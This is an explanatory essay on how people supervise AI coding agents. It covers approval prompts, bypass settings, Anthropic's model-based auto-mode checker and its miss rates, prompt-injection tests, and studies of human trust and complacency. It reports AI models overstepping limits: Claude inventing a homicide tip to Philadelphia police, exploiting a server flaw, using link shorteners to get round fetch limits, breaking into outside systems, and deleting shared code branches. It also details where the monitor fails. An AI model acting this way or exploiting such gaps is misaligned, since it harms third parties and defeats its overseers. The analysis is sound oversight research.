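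*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the worry about the next generation more directly. In the experiment, 52 programmers were randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group averaged 67 percent. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show what happens over a career, but random assignment makes it better evidence of cause than the Polish comparison.

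People who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs most when supervising an agent.

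## How did software agents come to work unattended?

The first widely used AI coding assistants could only make suggestions. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, showed the next few lines of code in grey, and they entered the file only if the programmer pressed a key to accept them. By 2026, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro was leaving coding agents to work overnight, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nuro's engineers review the finished work in the morning, hours after the agents made most of the decisions in it.

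### From suggesting code to running commands

The stages in between removed one check at a time. This table adapts the six levels of autonomy that Osmani uses for coding tools:

| Stage | What the tool does | What the person still checks |
|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Suggests the next few lines | Each suggestion, before it enters the file |
| Chat | Writes a function or a whole file on request | The code, while copying it into the project and running it |
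| Supervised agent | Edits files and runs commands | Each consequential action, before it happens |
| Bounded task | Works through a whole bug or feature | The finished changes and the test results |
| Goal-driven work | Plans, changes and tests until it meets a set condition | The condition beforehand and the result afterwards |
| Many agents | Run in parallel, sometimes under a managing agent | Evidence of the results, and whatever goes wrong |

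Programmers still use the earlier stages, often several in a day. Osmani recommends plain suggestions where errors would be serious or where the programmer hasn't yet formed a view.

With a chat assistant, nothing in the project changed until a person pasted the code in. They could paste it without reading it, but they knew that something had changed. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, made the pasting unnecessary. The language model proposes an action, the software around it carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one.

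Some of those actions are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. They made checking harder because a programmer can judge a suggested line of code by reading it, but to judge a command they have to predict what it will do on a particular machine. The same command might clear out a scratch folder on one computer and delete a customer's records on another.

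For longer tasks, programmers rely on evidence the agent produces, such as test results and screenshots. Osmani warns against "summary substitution", which means reading the agent's account of its work instead of the work itself.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The agent took about ten actions per request on average. It took eight when people kept most of the decisions about method and 16 when they left most of the planning to the agent as well.

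### Prompts, rules and bypasses

Claude Code originally showed an approval prompt before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic chose this default for safety, but its *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Users could reduce the number of prompts in several ways.

An allow-rule gives the agent standing permission to run one kind of command. A rule for the project's code formatter is narrow, because the formatter only tidies up layout. A rule for any command that starts with "python" looks similar but is very broad, since a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or run any other command.

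Bypass mode turns the prompts off altogether. The setting is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which makes the risk clear to users. A sandbox is safer. It isolates the agent from the rest of the computer and the network, so even a destructive command can do little damage. But someone has to configure it for each new tool, and it interferes with any task that needs the internet.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62 percent of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

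Many of the rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent allowed a programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did. Either way, Claude Code's official default, under which a person approved every command, was a poor description of how people used it.

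### One model checks another

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automated checker takes over most approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that the user's narrow allow-rules cover.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the files.
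3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Very broad allow-rules stop working while auto mode is on. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the checker.

The checker is itself a language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from swaying the verdict with a plausible excuse, and keeps instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page from reaching the checker. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the checker can't determine whether the agent found that job number in a search or made it up.

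Anthropic tried the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. The quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second look cut that to 0.4 percent. But the second look also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share the checker missed from 6.6 to 17 percent among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second look could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

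In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Human approvers can make this mistake too, although they know what they meant by the request.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it shuts the agent down.

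Anthropic has given internal examples of the kinds of actions the checker is meant to stop. Before auto mode, agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a live database. Later, the checker stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public site when it couldn't upload the report to an internal drive. It also stopped an agent from shutting down about two thousand running units of software and deleting training jobs that used hundreds of processors.

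Whether auto mode increases or reduces oversight depends on what the user did before. It adds a check for someone who ran everything in bypass mode. For someone who carefully read every command, Anthropic admits the checker is "arguably a regression". It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### From preview to default

Auto mode began as a preview for customers on the Team plan, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen another setting. Large organisations and customers who use Anthropic's API still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

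Anthropic justified the August change partly on the grounds that people approved 97 percent of the prompts, which suggested that many were clicking without reading. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers also supported the change, because the checker caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison is weakened because a language model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. If people preferred manual approval for risky work on live systems, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both modes prevented it equally well.

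Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave the checker a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the checker more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The attacks included a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known weaknesses.

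Less public evidence supports the October expansion. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published cover only Claude Code. The second tier also relies on version control, which can't undo actions such as sending an email.

### The same choices in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, where the agent can work freely, and requires approval when the agent needs to go outside it. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent takes over those approvals. Full Access mode removes the restrictions.

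In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested both products against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 succeeded with Auto-review and 137 with Full Access.

These results are better evidence about the models than about the checkers. Even in bypass mode, only 0.09 percent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had almost none left to block. Auto-review had many more to block, and it cut the number of successful attacks on Codex by about 70 percent. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. The testers used their own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into each company's version.

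Both companies arrived at the same arrangement, in which one AI system approves the actions of another and people deal with the remainder.

### Longer runs and different work

Anthropic collected the figures on how people use Claude Code from its own customers and staff. Outsiders can't easily check them, and other companies' agents may show different patterns. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people trust the product with long tasks.

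A turn is an uninterrupted stretch of work by Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that the median barely changed, so the increase in unattended work was concentrated in a small number of very long tasks.

The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests that frequent users were also building up trust and trying more ambitious work. That is plausible, but turn length is a crude measure of independence because it also depends on how fast the model runs. A slow model can take 45 minutes to do something quite simple. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled within weeks and people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

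Anthropic's staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Checking less may have been sensible in that case, because the agent had improved.

The kind of work also changed. Software engineering still made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's early 2026 sample, but within Claude Code the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. Operating software, which includes deploying it, rose from 14 to 21 percent, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20 percent. Some of the growth was therefore in work with higher stakes or results that are harder to check.

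### A false tip to the police

Agents that use the web can affect people who have never heard of them. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The model had made up the sighting, and the website contained no description.

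Anthropic had told its Claude model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, which sounded harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. Nobody had decided to give the model a task as serious as one involving a murder inquiry, but the random choice of page led to one.

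The tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October and published an account on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police hadn't noticed the tip either. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The only safeguard that worked was a spam filter that had nothing to do with Anthropic. If the filter had let the message through, detectives could have been looking for an invented witness for more than two months before anyone at Anthropic knew about the mistake.

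Osmani suggests judging an agent's independence partly by how quickly its user would find out that it had gone wrong. A programmer whose agent breaks the code may find out within minutes, when a test fails. In Philadelphia the form went through, so no error signaled a problem. The logs recorded the model's action, but they could only help once someone read them.

An automated checker like auto mode's might not have stopped the tip. The checker compares each action with what the user asked for, and Anthropic had asked for tasks on whatever page came up. A person who read an approval prompt would have had a better chance of stopping it.

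The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The Philadelphia tip fits that description poorly, since nothing blocked the model from using the form.

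Anthropic found these cases in a review of past activity that it began in July. Such reviews are slow and can miss cases, as the company had already learned from more serious incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a search of about 141,000 records missed a January break-in, which staff found only in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

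Anthropic responded to the October findings by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company also acknowledged its safety training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer. Thirteen days after publishing those findings, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps.

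## Does trust earned on easy tasks carry over to harder ones?

Anthropic suggested that frequent users of Claude Code gave it more ambitious work partly because they had come to trust it. Early delegation would lead to overtrust only if that trust also carried over to kinds of work users hadn't yet seen the agent do. Experiments with robots and AI systems suggest that it carries over only partly. Trust carries over most between tasks that look alike, and more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy ones to hard ones.

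### A household robot and a simulated car

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested 32 people, mostly in their twenties, with two machines. Participants watched a Fetch robot pick up objects or find its way around a laboratory that resembled a studio apartment. They also wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car while it parked or dealt with junctions.

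Each participant sorted twelve tasks by kind and difficulty, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to succeed at three of them. Next, they watched it either succeed at two other tasks or fail at both. They then rated their trust in it on the original three tasks again.

After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in an untried task of the same kind, and by 1.78 points from their trust in a task of a different kind. Watching one kind of task still slightly changed people's trust in the other, for example from picking up a bottle to navigation.

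After a success, trust also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. When people had watched the car succeed, their trust in an easier manoeuvre differed by 1.25 points from their trust in the one they had watched, compared with 2.43 points for a harder one. For the household robot, the gaps were 0.5 and 2.0 points, assuming the two averages are swapped in the paper's text, since as printed they contradict its conclusion. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but that result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

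These results are mildly reassuring for delegating easy tasks first, because people who had seen the machine succeed at easy tasks were still much less confident about hard ones. But their trust in it on hard tasks may still have risen, since they expected less of it there to begin with. Participants had also just sorted the tasks into groups, which may have encouraged them to rate by group. They saw only two demonstrations, and their answers had no consequences.

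### A model of trust transfer

Earlier models often treated trust in a robot as a single number. Soh and colleagues gave it a separate value for each task and linked the values of tasks that seem related. Their model is Bayesian, meaning that a person starts with an expectation and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. It places each task at a point on a map. If two tasks are a distance *d* apart, their relatedness is

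*r* = exp(−*d*²)

which is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

A simplified version with two tasks shows how this works. Suppose the robot has an unknown skill score on each task, where a score of 0 gives it a 50 percent chance of success and a score of 1 gives it about 84 percent. The person's best guess for both tasks is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Seeing one success on the first task raises the estimated score for that task by 0.56, and raises the estimate for the second task by 0.56*r*. Luck affects each attempt as much as uncertainty about skill does, so the correlation between the two outcomes is *r*/2, and the expected chance of success on the second task becomes

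1/2 + arcsin(*r*/2)/π

| Relatedness of the two tasks | Expected chance of success on the second task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 0.4 | 56 percent |
| 0.8 | 63 percent |
| 1 (the same task) | 67 percent |

The increase is almost exactly proportional to the relatedness. The model can account for difficulty by starting harder tasks at a lower score. If the second task starts at −1, the person gives the robot a 24 percent chance of succeeding at it. With a relatedness of 0.8, a success on the easy task raises that chance to 34 percent. A success on the hard task raises the expected chance on the easy one from 50 to 71 percent, because it is more surprising and so more informative.

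Carrying trust over is therefore reasonable if the person correctly judges how related the tasks are. Someone who estimates the relatedness at 0.8 when the tasks have nothing in common will, after one success on the first task, expect a 63 percent chance of success on the second, when the correct figure is 50 percent. The rule of three avoids this mistake by counting only trials of the same task.

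The computer version of the model made a mistake of this kind. The researchers had placed tasks on the map based on the words describing them. After the robot steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.61 out of 1 for "Pick up a banana" and 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". No person would make that error, but someone supervising a coding agent might make a subtler one, since tidying up a test file and tidying up a customer database sound alike.

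The model still predicted people's ratings better than a model with one trust score per person. For household tasks left out of its training, the most accurate version was off by an average of 0.16 on the same scale, compared with 0.20 for the single-score model.

### Three experiments that found little transfer

In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) moved people between two virtual settings. In the first experiment, 26 people spent three minutes on a spaceship, where a robot welded damaged tubes on their instructions. They then met the same robot in a warehouse. For each of ten jobs there, they rated the robot's capability and their trust in it from 1 to 5, and chose whether to give the robot the job or do it themselves. Another 25 people saw only the warehouse.

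The median trust rating was 3.4 among people who had worked with the robot and 3.3 among those who hadn't, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many jobs they gave it. The one clear exception was repairing broken equipment, where median trust was 3.5 in the first group and 2 in the second. The first group had seen a welder come out of the robot's body while on the spaceship, and the second didn't know it had one.

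In the second experiment, 29 new people used a faulty robot on the spaceship. During training it misheard a command, reported that a damaged tube was fine, got its welder stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. Median trust in the warehouse was 3.35, almost the same as before.

In the third experiment, held online, 52 people each watched a video of the robot doing one warehouse job and rated how much they trusted it to do another, then repeated this with three more pairs of jobs. Trust rose with the similarity of the jobs for 12 people, fell for 23 and showed no correlation for 17. Law and colleagues conclude that transfer depends only on the individual's background and judgement.

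That conclusion is too strong. A correlation based on four points can easily come out positive or negative by chance, so the split may be mostly noise. The first two experiments had about 25 people per group and could have missed a moderate effect. The faulty robot also made its mistakes during training and worked properly afterward.

The welder result fits the earlier study, because repairing tubes resembles repairing equipment more than it resembles stacking boxes. But two other warehouse jobs that the researchers had matched to the robot's work on the spaceship showed no such effect. People may have carried over little more than the fact that the robot has a welder. Army leaders were similarly selective with SWORDS, which they kept behind sandbags despite the TALON's good record in bomb disposal.

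### One AI system, three kinds of work

A chat assistant encourages people to carry trust from one task to another more than a robot does, because it handles very different tasks through the same window. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 Americans three tasks to do with what looked like a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60 percent at planning a day's travel and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures.

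Each person did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, with a bonus for good performance. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. On a scale of 0 to 100, someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's began the next task about 3 to 4 points higher. Temperament could explain some of this, since trusting people may give high estimates throughout. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's first estimate on the next one, provided the analysis left out their own last estimate. Temperament can't explain that, because the order of the tasks was random.

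Biswas and colleagues treat the carry-over as irrational because the three accuracy levels were unrelated. But participants could not have known that, and some carry-over between tasks done by one system is sensible in the Bayesian model. Carry-over does the most harm when someone moves from a task the AI does well to one it does badly, such as from pictures to grammar. People also revised their estimates only about half as fast as Bayes' rule implies, so a bad starting estimate lasted longer than it should have.

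The effect on what people actually delegated was probably modest. When people's belief was 10 points higher, their odds of delegating were 17 to 20 percent higher. At that rate, a 10-point difference between two people's estimates, of which 3 points carried over, would raise the odds by only about 5 percent, and a 60-point difference would raise them by about a third.

### Skill and intention

Trust also depends on what people think a machine is trying to achieve. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala et al., 2019) separated this from skill in an online game in which 400 people worked with a simulated drone. The drone had to choose between two search locations that differed in weather and number of targets. Some versions coped better with bad weather, and some took bigger risks to find more targets. Participants could accept the drone's choice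 or give up points to take over.

After five rounds, participants moved on to mapping and firefighting, where they no longer saw the results. Mapping needed the same skill as searching (taking photographs in bad weather) but involved no choice about risk. Firefighting involved the same choice about risk as searching but needed a new skill.

On a scale from 0 to 1, people's judgement of the drone's skill shifted by an average of 0.14 between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Their judgement of its willingness to take risks shifted by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for firefighting. Each judgement carried over slightly better to the task where it was relevant, which was mapping for skill and firefighting for risk-taking. People also delegated more when they thought the drone shared their attitude to risk.

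This matters for the order of delegation because easy tasks may never require a choice between safety and a better result. An agent can build a long record of skill on such tasks without giving evidence of how it would choose.

### Agents that send emails

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. After each task they rated the agent on five-point scales, with these average results:

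| Task | Success | Trust | Wish that the agent would ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust fell when the agent sent an email and recovered on the next task. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the fall to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent it without asking. One had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to pause first. Checking the file had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right version and left the student to submit it.

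Students also rated the email as the least successful task, so poorer work may explain some of the fall in trust. It is less likely to explain why they so strongly wanted the agent to ask first. Students gave the ratings after seeing the agent do each task, so the ratings show that trust varied by task but not how much students would have trusted the agent beforehand.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, followed 10 people for two days as they used an agent to schedule seminar speakers by email, with language models playing the speakers. On a seven-point scale, participants' comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8, and their comfort with letting it send emails automatically rose from about 3 to 4.3. But comfort with automatic sending did not change significantly for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something. One participant said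 these emails usually fall outside the plan.

Two days of success therefore made people more willing to delegate routine messages, but not messages that needed fresh judgement. Part of the reason may be that the agent stopped and asked whenever a speaker's reply fell outside its rules. With ten people and no comparison group, Long and colleagues could not separate the effect of experience from that of this design.

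### Early failures and easy failures

The timing of a failure should affect how people behave along the way more than what they finally believe. Suppose someone starts as if they had already seen one success and one failure, so they expect a 50 percent success rate. They then watch ten attempts, one of which fails. If the failure comes first, their estimate falls to 33 percent (1/3) under Bayes' rule, then rises to 83 percent (10/12) after nine successes. If the failure comes last, their estimate rises to 91 percent (10/11), then falls to the same 83 percent. Someone who sees the failure first should therefore be more wary until the last attempt.

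Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with an automated aid for identifying faults, and varied how long participants worked with the aid before it failed. The aid's failures affected trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did.

Failures on easy tasks can be especially damaging. In 2006 Madhavan and colleagues had people look for targets with an automated aid that missed either easy or difficult ones. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and they performed worse overall. They apparently assumed that an aid that missed easy targets couldn't be relied on to find difficult ones.

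A larger recent test found little sign of this effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with each success worth 50 cents.

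The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true difference could still be around three cents, as much as the effect of two extra errors. Further analysis suggested that errors on easy diagrams may have mattered more to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Other people may have already learned that AI systems sometimes fail at things people find simple.

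Participants in the household robot study assumed that a machine that succeeds at a hard task can also do an easier one of the same kind. That assumption is usually safe with people, but it could lead a supervisor to relax too early when moving an AI system to simpler work.

### Stated trust and behaviour

Some of these studies recorded only what people said about a machine, while others also gave them something to decide:

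| Study | What people reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Soh and colleagues | Trust in each task | Not measured |
| Law and colleagues | Capability and trust | Gave the robot a job or kept it |
| Biswas and colleagues | Estimated accuracy | Let the AI answer or answered themselves |
| Xie and colleagues | Trust, skill and risk-taking | Let the drone choose or paid to take over |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Trust and wish for approval | Not measured |
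| Long and colleagues | Comfort and reliance | Not measured in the two-day study |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Trust | Complacency in using the aid |
| Madhavan and colleagues | Trust | Agreed or disagreed with the aid |
| Anthis and colleagues | Usefulness of AI | Bid money to use the tool |

Most of the behaviour in the right-hand column is a choice about whether to delegate or accept advice, but the overtrust hypothesis is about how closely people check the work afterwards. Only Reichenbach and colleagues measured complacency, and their participants did not move to a riskier task.

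Participants' stated trust did not always match how often they delegated. In the drone game, the researchers told half the participants that another person was steering. Those participants reported more trust than the others but did not delegate significantly more often. Stated trust alone also predicted delegation less well than trust combined with judgments of skill and intention.

The diagram experiment produced a similar split between ratings and bids. People's ratings of how useful AI was to them fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones, a difference that was barely significant on a one-sided test. The ratings alone would have supported the idea that errors on easy tasks do more damage, but people's bids did not clearly support it.

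## Does approving harmless actions wear down attention?

Approving harmless actions probably does wear down attention, but people who approve a machine's actions miss a lot even before they tire. Experiments suggest that people supervising a mostly reliable machine overlook its rare errors for three reasons: their attention moves to other work, they learn that checking seldom finds anything, and rare errors are harder to spot than common ones even for someone who is looking.

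### Watching gauges while flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people spent four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulator. In one experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer watched the gauges. In the other, participants only supervised the computer.

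An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the busier version, with 24 people, in more detail. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of four gauges drifted out of range. The computer usually detected and corrected it. If it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key.

The computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some participants and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. All participants were told to concentrate on steering and fuel, but were also warned that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

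In the first ten minutes, people whose computer had constant reliability and people whose computer had varying reliability did not differ significantly in how many of its missed faults they caught. After 40 minutes, the varying-reliability group was catching more than 80 percent of the missed faults, while the constant-reliability group still caught far fewer. When the computer stopped detecting faults for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

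Whether the constant computer was good or bad made no significant difference. Someone with the worse one had seven faults to catch every ten minutes, so checking would often have found one. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. That fits the results, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference between the good and bad computers.

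When supervising the computer was their only task, people caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. In these experiments, people became complacent only when they had other tasks. This is a problem for supervisors of software agents, because people usually delegate work so they can do something else. A harmful command is also much harder to recognise than a drifting gauge.

### When the machine also chooses the action

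A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing the situation. They ranked the systems by automation and by people's results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and 0 when they are unrelated.

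| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. This trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed the situation with systems that also chose the action. The rank correlation (tau) was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, and the researchers ranked results by whether differences were statistically significant, ignoring their size.

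Someone who answers an agent's approval prompts is on the riskier side of that line, because the agent has already chosen the command. But the experiments measured how well people took over a task by hand, not how well they noticed that a proposed command was harmful.

### Rare targets

Psychologists have mostly used visual searches to study how hard it is to spot rare things. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent of trials did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

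Some of this is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose that 90 percent of dangerous commands look suspicious at a glance, and so do 5 percent of harmless ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, the chance that a suspicious-looking one is dangerous is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 95 percent.

If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance falls to

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8 percent.

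A person who only wants to be right as often as possible should approve the command in the second case. That policy is terrible if the command might delete a customer database, but people learn to follow it because almost every approval turns out fine. Psychologists use the term "criterion shift" for a change in how much evidence someone demands. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse such shifts across many experiments, and point out that the target appears well under 1 percent of the time in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

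Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If people miss targets because they demand too much evidence, a reminder of the stakes might help, but if their minds have wandered, they probably need a break.

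Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. It also describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team to reduce the effect, only one of which increased detection. That attempt mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

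### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested approval prompts directly in 2026. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's automated checker.

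The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the checker blocked 89 percent. Anthropic's counts of where the two disagreed make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands the checker allowed, or about 5 percent. If they had reviewed everything the checker allowed, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

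Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline could reflect differences between testers rather than attention wearing down. Testers who click without reading may also reach 50 prompts sooner, which would put more of them in the late group. Showing the dangerous command at a random point in the session would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the research company did so. It also doesn't give the size of the late group; if the group had 60 people, 5 percent would be three of them.

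Even if the whole decline is real, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Most seem never to have read the prompts closely.

The testers probably did worse than programmers would at work. They weren't in their own codebases, so a destructive command couldn't harm anything they cared about, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

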